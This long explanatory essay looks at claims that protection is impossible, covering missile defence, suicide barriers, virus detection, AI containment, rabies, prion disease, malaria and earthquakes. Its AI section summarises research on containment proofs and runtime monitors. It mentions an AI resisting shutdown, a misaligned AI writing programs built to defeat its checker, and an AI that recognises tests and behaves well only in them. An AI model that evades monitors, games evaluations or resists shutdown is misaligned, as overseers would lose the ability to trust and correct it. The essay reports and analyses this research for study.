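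A defence that stops most missiles is very useful against ordinary explosives. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and about half failed on their own. With advance warning and help from several allies, Israel stopped perhaps 60 to 80% of the rest, and the damage was small. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads and been aimed at cities, the same success rate would have led to catastrophe.

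### Why attack has stayed cheaper

The defender has to stop nearly all warheads, everywhere, because the attacker chooses the time and the target and needs only one to get through. A decoy balloon costs almost nothing compared with a $70 million interceptor, and each planned replacement interceptor will cost more than $500 million, including development. In 1985 the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze proposed that a defence should be cheaper to expand than the attack it was meant to stop. In 2012 the US National Academies judged the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system deficient by every basic principle of cost-effective defence.

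The attacker can also wait to see what the defender builds. Russia has responded to American missile defence with a nuclear-powered underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, neither of which would fly through space where the interceptors wait. China is developing decoys and gliding warheads that can manoeuvre. (Virus writers and antivirus companies have a similar contest, but a company can survive letting many viruses through.)

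In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a defence meant to stop missiles from Russia and China as well as smaller powers. Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle* reported a price of $175 billion and a promise that it would work before his term ends in January 2029. Also in May 2025, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based interceptors needed to stop just one or two missiles from a smaller power could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

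Supporters of the project are far more confident. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) said that the United States could now build a comprehensive defence if it chose to. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence also deters attacks and gives leaders more time to decide. The deterrence argument is stronger, because an enemy who does not know which missiles will get through may decide not to fire any. The physicists left such benefits out of their study. But there is still little evidence that the United States could stop an attack once it had begun. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk to the American Physical Society in April 2026, said the existing system had not yet demonstrated a reliable defence against a realistic threat.

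So the sceptics have been right so far, as nearly 70 years of well-funded work has not produced a reliable defence. Their evidence does not show that one is impossible in principle. A cheap way to tell warheads from balloons would help a great deal, although the attacker would then look for a way round that too.

### Do suicide barriers only move deaths elsewhere?

For decades, people who opposed a barrier on San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge argued that anyone it stopped would die by suicide somewhere else. This is a claim of displacement, and it treats a person in crisis much like an enemy captain looking for an unguarded route. A person in crisis is not an adversary. Many are unsure whether they want to die, and the most dangerous time often passes. (People who need support can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland.)

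The psychologist Richard Seiden tested the claim in 1978. He traced 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at the bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The rest had died by suicide or other violent means, a far higher share than in the general population but far lower than the claim implies. One weakness of the study is that people who accept help from a police officer or passer-by may differ from people whom only a barrier would stop.

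The bridge's managers finished installing a net along its full length in January 2024. A study in *Injury Prevention*, summarised by the BMJ Group, compared the periods before, during and after installation. The last row of the table adds the bridge's figures for 2025.

| Period | Suicides per month | Interventions by other people per month |
|---|---|---|
| Before (January 2000 to July 2018) | 2.48 | 8.22 |
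| During (August 2018 to December 2023) | 1.83 | 14.42 |
| After (2024) | 0.67 | 11 |
| After (2025) | 0.33 | 7.8 |

Before the net, about 30 people died by suicide at the Golden Gate Bridge in a typical year. Eight did so in 2024 and four in 2025. Nobody died there between June and December 2025. SFist's *Two Years In, Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Prevention Nets* (2026) reported one death in the first 20 days of 2026. Staff and passers-by also intervened more often in 2024 than before the work began, so the net may not explain all of that year's drop. But in 2025 interventions fell and deaths still halved.

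The study could not measure whether people had died at other places or in other ways. Rodríguez (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%*, quotes a survivor who believes that people will find other ways and that the $224 million should have gone to mental health care. The fall in deaths at the bridge does not settle how the money should have been spent.

The evidence on displacement is better in other cities. In Melbourne, a barrier on the West Gate Bridge ended suicides there. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* (Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues, 2023) found 65% fewer suicides by jumping across the state of Victoria than expected from earlier trends, and no sign that the deaths had moved to other bridges.

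But the 65% depends heavily on the trend. Suicides at places other than bridges rose from 93 in the nine years before the work to 143 in the nearly nine years after it. The statistical model treats this as part of a rise already under way, but some of it could be displacement. Deaths from falls dropped much less as a share of all suicides in the state, from 4.6% to 3.6%.

The total number of suicides in Victoria did not noticeably change, but this is weak evidence for displacement because the bridge had accounted for only about 10 of the state's roughly 600 suicides a year. Even if the barrier prevented all of those deaths, the total would have fallen by less than 2%, too little to detect amid normal year-to-year variation.

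*Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* pooled many studies and found that barriers reduced suicides at bridges by 84%. The rate at nearby sites was almost unchanged on average, though the uncertainty ranged from a 15% fall to a 20% rise. The results from Auckland, New Zealand, are less encouraging. According to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, deaths at one bridge rose from 1.0 to 3.2 a year after the city removed a barrier, and stopped when it put up a better one, but the number of similar deaths across the city did not change. These numbers are small, so they are weak evidence either way.

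The gas that people in Britain used for cooking and heating was once poisonous, and in the early 1960s it was involved in more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually replaced it with non-poisonous gas. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported that suicides fell by 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Some people did turn to other means, but the total would hardly have fallen if nearly everyone had done so. Other changes may have contributed to the fall, but suppliers replaced the gas for commercial reasons and not in response to the suicide rate, which makes it easier to believe that the new gas caused much of the fall.

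## Do proofs of impossibility rule out practical protection?

Sceptics of missile defence argue from costs and test results, which better technology could change. Some claims that protection against computer viruses or AI is impossible rest instead on mathematical proofs. No invention can overturn a correct proof, so whether practical protection is possible depends on exactly what the proof rules out.

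### The halting problem

A computer program is a list of instructions. Some programs finish, while others run forever because an instruction keeps sending the computer back to an earlier one. The *halting problem* is to write one program that can examine any other program and correctly determine whether it will finish. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such program can exist.

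Running the program and waiting does not solve the problem, because a program that is still running after a million steps might finish on the next one, as the computer scientist David Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Even short programs can be hard to predict. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. It will find one only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false, and as of November 2026 mathematicians had neither proved nor disproved the conjecture.

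A simplified version of the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. Given the text of any program, it outputs either "finishes" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. Write a new program, called Contrary, that runs the checker on Contrary's own text and then does the opposite of the result.
3. If the checker outputs "finishes", Contrary runs forever. If it outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.
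4. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do, such as whether a program ever deletes a file.

A checker could still be right about most programs and give no answer for the rest. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in theory someone could run a program until it stopped or repeated a state. But even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2¹³¹⁰⁷² states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so nobody could wait that long.

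### Why no program can identify every virus

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, then a graduate student in California, spent eight hours writing a program that copied itself into other programs. Cohen (1987) reports in *Computer Viruses* that he tested it five times with permission, and each time it gave him full control of the system within an hour. The fastest attack took less than five minutes. The administrators then banned further security experiments.

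Cohen also proved that no program can tell viruses from harmless programs without ever making a mistake. The argument in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) resembles Turing's:

1. Suppose a detector labels every program correctly as "virus" or "harmless".
2. An attacker writes a program that runs the detector on the program's own code.
3. If the detector outputs "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is harmless and the detector is wrong.
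4. If the detector outputs "harmless", the program infects other files, so the detector is wrong again.

Cohen wrote in 1987 that "the only provably 'safe' policy as of this time is isolationism", meaning that computers should not share information at all. He thought it might be impossible to reconcile sharing with security against viruses.

But he still proposed defences. He pointed out that someone can build a detector for any particular virus, although an attacker can then write a virus that evades that detector. If the detector looks for "1234567" on a program's first line, for example, the attacker can change it to "123456". He suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses, and slowing infections by protecting the few users who shared the most files. *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure* (Lemos, 2003) reports that the US National Science Foundation refused to fund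 his research on countermeasures because the subject "wasn't of current interest".

### What defenders did instead

Antivirus companies accepted that their scanners would make errors. Suppose a scanner checks a million files, of which 100 are infected. If it catches 99% of the infected files and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the clean ones, it will flag 99 infected files and about 1,000 clean ones. The company can reduce false alarms by making the scanner less sensitive, but then it will miss more viruses.

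Engineers also restricted what programs can do. Evans describes a simple version in which the computer lets a suspicious program change only a temporary copy of the files, then deletes the copy. The program can't infect anything permanently, and nobody has to work out beforehand whether it is a virus. Deleting every change would also make most legitimate programs useless, so real systems are more selective. For example, a phone normally stops one app from altering another app's files.

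Companies also prepare to recover from attacks that succeed. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread through the shipping company Maersk. The company had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took about ten days and cost up to $300 million. The only surviving copy of some essential network data was on a machine in Ghana, which escaped the attack because a power cut had disconnected it.

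Nobody can say exactly how much harm these measures prevent, because there is no similar internet without them. Attacks still do a lot of damage, but billions of people use shared networks every day, and they could hardly do so if defence made no difference.

In 2026 AI made it harder to keep up with repairs. In October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* reports that researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI's and Google's models. News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, but no mass attacks. Defenders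 had found the flaws first, but website owners still had to install the fixes before they were attacked. Hurried repairs can also cause failures. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed a hurried repair for a November outage at the National Security Agency.

### Could anyone check whether a superintelligence will do harm?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the halting problem to AI. The paper attracted wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. Its central argument is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another that is known to be impossible:

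1. Suppose a perfect harm checker can predict, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T*. Write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation, where it can't affect the outside world, and then does something harmful if *T* finishes.
3. The new program harms people only if *T* finishes.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* finishes. Since *T* could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

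The paper then assumes that a superintelligence could run any program on data as complex as the state of the world. Predicting whether it would do harm would therefore require predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the proof rules out a method that works for every program, while engineers need to check particular programs. No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also proved that an operating system does what its designers specified. They could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and write its code so that it is easier to check. CSER added that complex AI systems could still be hard to predict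 in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They said that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as train-scheduling software, and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted in this way. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. One of their own examples shows how much people can prove about individual cases. They mentioned about 40 tiny programs, each with five working states, that seemed to run forever although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers settled whether each program of that size runs forever, even though the general problem is undecidable.

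The paper's definition of containment is also very demanding. A control strategy has to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act when there is not. A strategy that blocked every action would prevent all the harm but fail this test, because it would also block harmless actions. The published abstract accordingly says that "total containment" is impossible.

A guard can also let a program run and block a forbidden action when the program attempts it. Pérez-Acle shows that watching a program can catch every violation of a simple ban, although no checkable set of rules can certify in advance every program that will obey the ban. But the guard has to recognize which actions are harmful, and a superintelligence might do harm through a series of steps that each looked innocent.

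### Building systems that people can check

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building AI only from parts that engineers have proved safe, and ensuring it always stops. A second program would then check each output and replace any bad one with a safe default. The main difficulty is writing a checker that detects every bad output. The guarantee also fails if an AI works in an open-ended loop, as many AI agents do, unless its designers limit the number of steps.

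Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that such a check covers only one fixed system. If the AI can rewrite itself, no general method can determine whether each new version will still be safe. Using another equally general AI as a supervisor doesn't solve this, because the same question applies to the supervisor. This is a serious problem for an AI that modifies itself freely. But developers could refuse to run any new version they had not managed to check, although they would then reject some safe ones.

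In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle to checking them was "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about ordinary software, since programmers rarely write programs designed to defeat a checker, but a misaligned AI might write them on purpose. A cautious gatekeeper could reject those programs as unproven, but it would also have to reject some useful ones.

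### The broader case that AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that researchers should show that a problem is solvable before investing heavily in it, and that nobody has shown this for control of a superintelligence. He illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" There are four ways it could respond:

- Under *explicit* control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
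- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under *aligned* control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it waits for no order and drives the passenger to a gym, because exercise would be good for them.

Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both control and safety. If they keep control, they may give harmful orders, and if the AI decides, they have lost control. But a self-driving car that is told to stop and pulls over at the first safe place seems to give its passengers a good deal of both. His argument rules out having both in full, but it doesn't establish how much of both people could have.

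Yampolskiy accepts that researchers might achieve "Safer AI", but considers it insufficient because, where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Although humanity either survives or does not, cutting a 50% risk of extinction to 1% would be an enormous improvement. He has not softened his view, saying in an April 2026 interview with Triggernometry that humanity had already lost the battle for control and should turn to narrow AI.

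Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, calls the containment problem "fundamentally unsolvable" and gives five reasons:

- *Incompleteness:* some orders, such as "Disobey this order", contradict themselves.
- *Indeterminacy:* no written code can settle every moral question.
- *Incorrigibility:* an AI may resist being shut down if that would interfere with its goals.
- *Unverifiability:* a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that its own reasoning is sound, so an AI could not fully vouch for a more powerful successor.
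- *Incomputability:* no program can predict every harmful act, as Alfonseca and colleagues argued.

These reasons vary in strength. People can avoid giving self-contradictory orders, and designers might be able to reduce an AI's tendency to resist shutdown. But Haider argues only against complete control, which she defines as fully predicting an AI's actions and keeping it safe in every possible situation. Despite its title, her paper argues for mitigation through monitoring, human oversight and imperfect containment with a "small but non-zero error rate".

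### Perpetual motion or flight?

Remmelt Ellen's essay *The Control Problem* (2023) asks people who take comfort from past inventions how they know that safe advanced AI is merely difficult, like flight, and not impossible, like perpetual motion. Flying machines and moon rockets once seemed impossible, but people eventually built them. Inventors also spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines, which really are impossible.

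A machine that does work forever without fuel is impossible because it conflicts with a law of physics. If it keeps 99% of its energy on each cycle, it will have about 37% left after 100 cycles. Better bearings can slow the loss, but the machine can't keep giving out energy that it doesn't receive. Birds fly, so no such law prevented flight. Inventors lacked a light enough engine and a good way to steer.

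To show that safe AI is impossible in the way perpetual motion is, someone would have to define it exactly and show that it contradicts an established law or theorem. Turing and Cohen did this for programs that would check other programs perfectly. Ellen's essay, which draws on the work of the philosopher Forrest Landry, outlines such an argument for AI but leaves out the formal reasoning. It says that machines able to maintain themselves would gradually evolve to change the planet to suit their own needs. For example, making computer chips requires temperatures above 1,400°C, which would kill a person. The essay says people could not stop this process because control systems can track only a small part of what the machines do.

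This could happen, but the argument does not show that it must. Chip factories already keep their furnaces indoors. Whether machines would keep doing so depends on whether harmful changes spread faster than people or other machines can correct them.

A follow-up essay, *designing for perpetual control*, quotes Yampolskiy's comparison of AI safety to a "perpetual safety device" that must keep every new version as safe as the last. If each version carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 100 versions would be:

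0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

But the risk could change from version to version. If each version's risk were half that of the one before, starting at 1%, the total risk would stay below 2% however many versions followed. No known law prevents this, though nobody has shown how to achieve it. The risk could also rise if more capable systems were harder to check.

These proofs therefore don't rule out reducing the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level, though no one yet knows how to do it. They show that no checker can avoid every mistake, but they have no bearing on whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Even Ellen defines safety as keeping the chance of human extinction below some reasonable percentage. People would still have to agree on that percentage.

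They would also need evidence that the risk was that low. As a rule of thumb, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, and the tests must resemble real use. Cohen's contradictory virus changes its behaviour according to the detector's verdict. An AI that could recognise a test might similarly behave well in all 3,000 tests and differently in real use.

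## Which claims that nothing could be done have held up?

Doctors have long said that they cannot save patients once rabies symptoms begin, and most seismologists say that they cannot predict earthquakes. No theorem rules out a rabies cure or an earthquake forecast, but both claims have held up so far, with a handful of exceptions for rabies. Malaria belongs with these cases for a different reason. Experts once expected to eradicate it and failed.

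### Rabies before and after the first symptoms

When a rabid animal bites someone, the virus enters the wound and travels along the nerves to the brain, usually over one to three months. The person feels well during this time, and doctors can still clean the wound, inject antibodies around it and give a course of vaccine, so that the immune system can destroy the virus before it reaches the brain. Lacy, Phasuk and Scholand (2024), in *Human Rabies Treatment*, report that this treatment works if doctors give it correctly and in time.

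Once the rabies virus is in the brain, it is very hard to attack. It causes little inflammation at first, so the *blood–brain barrier*, which keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain, stays closed to antibodies and drugs. The antiviral drug ribavirin stops the virus in a laboratory dish, but doctors cannot get enough of it into the brain. According to *Lyssaviruses and rabies*, more than 99.9% of patients die. In June 2025 a woman died of rabies in England, about four months after a puppy in Morocco gave her a scratch that had seemed too slight to worry about.

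*Novel Approaches to the Prevention and Treatment of Rabies* lists five people who survived rabies before 2004, all of whom had received vaccine before they fell ill. In 2004, doctors in Milwaukee treated a 15-year-old girl who had caught rabies from a bat bite and had received no vaccine. They thought rabies might kill by disrupting the brain's signals without destroying many of its cells, so suppressing her brain activity might keep her alive long enough for her immune system to clear the virus. They put her into a coma with sedatives and gave her antiviral drugs, and she survived with some lasting neurological problems.

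Other hospitals copied this *Milwaukee protocol*, mostly without success. Lacy and colleagues cite at least 53 documented failures. *Comparing clinical protocols for the treatment of human rabies* gives a more hopeful count of 11 survivors among 39 patients treated with the protocol or a Brazilian version of it. A 28% survival rate would be a huge improvement, but doctors are more likely to publish a survival than a death, so the true rate may be lower.

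It is also unclear whether the coma saved anyone. Almost all of the nearly three dozen known survivors had received some vaccine or antibodies. Lacy and colleagues add that patients do better if they have their own antibodies in the first week of illness, or if they caught the virus from an American bat. The girl in Milwaukee had both advantages. *Recovery from rabies, a universally fatal disease* describes a man in India who survived with intensive care, and notes that death rates did not fall when others later used the protocol.

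Most rabies experts now recommend *palliation*, relieving the patient's suffering without trying to cure the disease. Lacy and colleagues would consider intensive treatment for patients with unusually good prospects. The girl's survival disproves the claim that rabies always kills unvaccinated patients, but nobody has found a treatment that reliably saves them. Someone may yet find one, since a single dose of an antibody called F11 reversed the signs of a closely related infection in mice.

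Tens of thousands of people still die of rabies each year, mainly in places with many unvaccinated dogs and poor access to treatment after a bite. Doctors could have saved nearly all of them with that treatment a few weeks before they died.

### Prion disease

*Prion diseases* also do much of their damage before anyone notices. The most common is Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, which affects one or two people per million each year. It begins when a normal brain protein called PrP folds into the wrong shape. The misfolded protein makes normal copies misfold, and these convert others. *Therapeutic strategies in prion disease* (Zhu, Bradford and Mabbott, 2026) reports that patients typically live less than a year after their first symptoms, and that no drug has proved able to change this.

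Doctors first tried existing drugs:

- Quinacrine, an old malaria drug, stopped misfolded protein from building up in infected cells but did not help mice, sheep or patients.
- The antibiotic doxycycline removed more than 90% of the misfolded protein in laboratory tests and prolonged the lives of infected hamsters, but failed in a clinical trial.
- Pentosan polysulphate hardly enters the brain from the blood, so doctors infused it directly into the brain. Some patients seemed to live a little longer, but the studies were small and observational.

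Newer drugs are designed to reduce the supply of normal PrP. The idea is well founded, because mice without PrP cannot develop the disease. *Divalent siRNA for prion disease* reports that halving the amount of PrP can make infected mice live up to three times as long, though all of them eventually die of the disease.

A simple model shows why such a drug needs to start early. Suppose the misfolded protein doubles every month and kills after 20 doublings, and the drug halves its growth rate:

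- With treatment from the beginning, the patient lives 40 months instead of 20.
- With treatment when two doublings remain, the patient lives another 4 months instead of 2.

The same drug adds 20 months in the first case and only two in the second. The real disease is more complicated, but the mouse results follow this pattern. According to *PrP turnover in vivo and the time to effect*, treatment worked best within 78 days of infection. Once clear symptoms had appeared, at around 132 days or later, it helped only some of the mice, mostly by prolonging the time they were ill. In earlier human trials, the typical patient lived only about two months after joining.

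The first drug of this kind to reach patients was ION717, from Ionis Pharmaceuticals. In a trial that began enrolling in 2024, Ionis gave 56 people either the drug or a placebo. Ionis (2026) announced in March that it would test another dosing schedule on about 20 more. *ION717 trial re-opens with 3rd dosing regimen* (2026) reports that the company called the early safety data encouraging but has released no results on whether the drug works. Ionis expects the last patient visit in February 2027.

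A second trial opened in April 2026 and will give 15 patients a single dose of a different PrP-lowering drug. Its organisers warn in *Divalent siRNA clinical trial is now recruiting* (2026) that in mice such drugs slow the disease but do not halt it or reverse symptoms. Another trial is testing efavirenz, an HIV drug that prolonged the lives of infected mice.

The CJD Foundation reports that the April trial now also accepts people who have no symptoms but carry a high genetic risk. Doctors can identify these people years before they fall ill, so they might benefit much more from a drug that does little for dying patients. Most CJD patients have no such warning, because their disease is not inherited.

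### Why malaria came back

In 1955 the WHO's member states set out to eradicate malaria. Cohen writes that they planned to spray insecticide inside homes on a "total coverage basis". That same year, the American malaria expert Paul Russell published a book called *Man's Mastery of Malaria*.

Many of the mosquitoes that carry malaria bite people indoors at night and then rest on a wall. If workers sprayed the walls with DDT, it would go on killing mosquitoes for months. The spraying did not have to kill all of them, because the parasite needs about 12 days to develop inside a mosquito before the insect can pass it on. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, the share that live for 12 days is:

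0.9¹² ≈ 28%

If spraying cuts daily survival to 70%, the share is:

0.7¹² ≈ 1.4%

Spraying would cut the number of mosquitoes old enough to transmit the parasite by 95%. Most parasites in people would die out within about three years, so planners expected that countries could stop spraying after a few years and rely on clinics to find the remaining cases.

Scientists had already seen mosquitoes become resistant to DDT in Greece, and the planners took this as a reason to hurry. The few mosquitoes that could survive DDT bred and passed on their resistance, without planning a response as missile designers do. Some species also rested outdoors, where nobody sprayed. By about 1960 some malaria parasites had become resistant to chloroquine, the main drug against them.

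Health services were often too weak to complete the eradication of malaria. Sri Lanka reported just 17 cases in 1963 and stopped spraying, but had more than 500,000 in 1969. The eradication campaign also weakened health services further. Henderson and Klepac describe how national malaria programmes reported to heads of state, worked separately from ordinary health services and usually paid more, so they attracted some of the best staff. The campaign cost more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, yet barely began in most of tropical Africa, where malaria was worst. In 1969 the WHO's members re-examined the goal of eradication, and countries turned to controlling the disease.

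René Dubos, who was wrong to dismiss smallpox eradication, was right about malaria. But the campaign against malaria still did a great deal of good. By 1978, 37 countries had eliminated the disease, most of them in Europe and the Americas. In India, cases fell from an estimated 75 million a year in the 1940s to about 100,000 in 1965. They rose to more than 6 million in 1976, still less than a tenth of the 1940s figure.

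There were still an estimated 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, according to WHO figures reported in Gulf Times' *WHO publishes malaria report 2025 showing deaths increase in 2024*. But WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that control measures helped to prevent another million deaths that year. This estimate comes from a model, as do the figures for lives saved by car safety standards. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that rising living standards and the growth of cities probably also helped.

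Resistance still threatens both malaria drugs and the insecticides in bed nets, but this time there are replacements. Newer types of net, including some with two active ingredients, now make up 84% of those distributed, and 25 countries are introducing malaria vaccines, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026).

Recent malaria results vary widely between countries. In Burkina Faso, reported deaths fell from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases* (2026) reports that cases there rose from 290 to 2,451 over the same period. Botswana's president said this showed how quickly malaria can return when countries let their defences lapse. In October 2026 a WHO official warned that Africa was off track to meet its targets. allAfrica's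 *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) lists causes including shrinking donor funding, resistance, climate change and measures that reach too few people.

The WHO now describes ending malaria "in our lifetime" as a real possibility. The history since 1955 is a good reason to doubt any deadline, but even if the WHO is wrong again, nets and drugs will have saved millions of people.

### Earthquakes that nobody can predict

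An earthquake happens when stress that has built up over decades or centuries overcomes the friction on a fault, often many kilometres underground. Seismologists can identify dangerous faults and estimate the chance of a large earthquake over the next 30 years. Short-term prediction is much harder because it requires giving the place, size and time of an earthquake days or weeks ahead. Large earthquakes seem to start in much the same way as small ones, and whether an earthquake keeps growing depends on stresses along the fault that nobody can measure in enough detail.

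The best-known test took place at Parkfield, California, where moderate earthquakes had struck about every 22 years since 1857. In 1985, US government scientists predicted another by 1993 and placed instruments around the fault. The earthquake came in September 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear warning.

In February 1975, a series of small shocks led Chinese officials to evacuate people in Haicheng before a large earthquake. But in July 1976, an earthquake with no similar warning destroyed the city of Tangshan and killed at least 240,000 people. Small shocks are a poor guide because most do not lead to a large earthquake.

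In 1997 the seismologist Robert Geller and three colleagues published *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* in *Science*. Researchers have kept trying to predict them. In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet combined satellite positioning data from before 90 large earthquakes and reported that faults began to slip faster about two hours ahead. Other scientists soon argued that shared errors in the data could explain the signal. Even if the signal was real, nobody could detect it before an individual earthquake.

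Engineers can protect people from an earthquake without knowing when it will happen. Most earthquake deaths happen when buildings collapse. Unreinforced brick and stone walls crack and fall, while steel bars let concrete bend without breaking apart. Modern building codes generally accept that a severe earthquake may ruin a building, provided the building stays up long enough for people to get out.

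Two strong earthquakes in April 2016 tested Japan's codes in the town of Mashiki. Engineers who surveyed its wooden houses found that these shares had collapsed:

- built before the stricter code of 1981: 28%
- built between 1981 and 2000: 9%
- built after the code became stricter again in 2000: 2%

Some of the difference may come from decay in the older houses, but this comparison is much better than one between countries because the houses stood in the same town. Codes also have to be enforced. Turkey had a modern code when earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people there in February 2023, but many builders had ignored it and the government had repeatedly legalised unsafe buildings.

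Two earthquakes in 2025 show how little the death toll depends on size alone. In July, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula caused hardly any deaths. A month later, a magnitude 6.0 earthquake killed more than 2,000 people in eastern Afghanistan, where many lived in houses of mud and stone. The Kamchatka earthquake released about 16,000 times as much energy, but it was offshore and few people live nearby, so sturdier buildings explain only part of the difference.

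People can even reduce the harm after an earthquake has begun. The most damaging waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second, so they take almost 30 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away. If instruments near the source detect the earthquake and send an alert within 10 seconds, people in the city get nearly 20 seconds to take cover. Japan's bullet trains brake automatically when an earthquake is detected. But anyone close to the source gets little or no warning and still depends on the building to withstand the shaking.

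### Why these claims lasted

The first symptoms of rabies and prion disease usually appear after brain damage is well under way, and the brain is hard to reach with drugs. Earthquake faults are similarly inaccessible, and nobody can measure the stresses deep inside one in detail, let alone relieve them. Malaria could be reached with the available tools, but resistance spread faster than poor countries could build the health services needed to eradicate the disease.

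These obstacles apply to particular measures at particular times. A doctor can still vaccinate someone the day after a bite, and a builder can still put steel in a wall. Some of the obstacles may also be overcome. If PrP-lowering drugs turn out to protect people who carry a dangerous mutation, prion disease will still be untreatable in most patients, but mainly because doctors find it too late.

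## How far can these cases be trusted as evidence?

Any collection of past claims that a problem could not be solved is likely to contain too many that proved wrong, because those are the ones people remember. Smallpox eradication is famous because it succeeded, but hardly anyone retells the story of a doctor who said in 1950 that nobody could cure a certain disease and was right. Counting how many claims in such a collection failed will therefore make experts look worse than they are.

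### Why famous errors mislead

An invented example shows how large this selection bias can be. Suppose experts make 100 futility claims and later events overturn 20 of them. Overturned claims make good stories, so people remember 80% of them but only 5% of the rest. Someone who collects cases from memory will find:

- overturned claims: 80% of 20 = 16
- surviving claims: 5% of 80 = 4

The collection suggests that experts are wrong 80% of the time, when the truth is 20%.

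We could correct the error if we knew how much more likely people are to remember overturned claims than correct ones. In this example they are 16 times as likely. The odds that a claim in the collection was wrong are 16 to 4, or 4 to 1, and dividing by 16 gives odds of 1 to 4 among all claims. If people were only four times as likely to remember an overturned claim, the same collection would mean that half of all claims were wrong. Nobody knows the ratio for real claims, and adding more famous cases would not help us find it.

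The bias matters less for explaining why a remedy worked. Vaccinating the contacts of smallpox patients stopped outbreaks for reasons that researchers could check, and those reasons hold regardless of how the case became famous.

Scott Alexander discusses a similar problem in an essay on Astral Codex Ten. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of one. Alexander enjoyed this example until he noticed that it had the same form as an argument he was mocking, which held that AI must be safe because people once worried needlessly about coffee. He argues that anyone who distrusts impossibility claims in general would have to show that the wrong ones outnumber the right ones. He adds that an example means much less if someone went looking for it than if it turned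 up in an unbiased survey.

Retelling can distort the examples as well. In September 1933 The Times reported Rutherford as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was discussing experiments that used far more energy than they released. He did not mention chain reactions, which Szilard thought of only after reading the report. Thomas Watson of IBM is often said to have predicted that the world needed about five computers, but there is no good evidence that he did. The story may come from his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine and got 18.

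Hindsight then makes the original experts look foolish. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results from President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow, and later to recall their estimates. When students believed something had happened, most remembered giving it a higher chance than they had. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tested political experts' forecasts for two decades, found that many of the experts did the same, according to Jason Collins's blog post *Expert Political judgment*.

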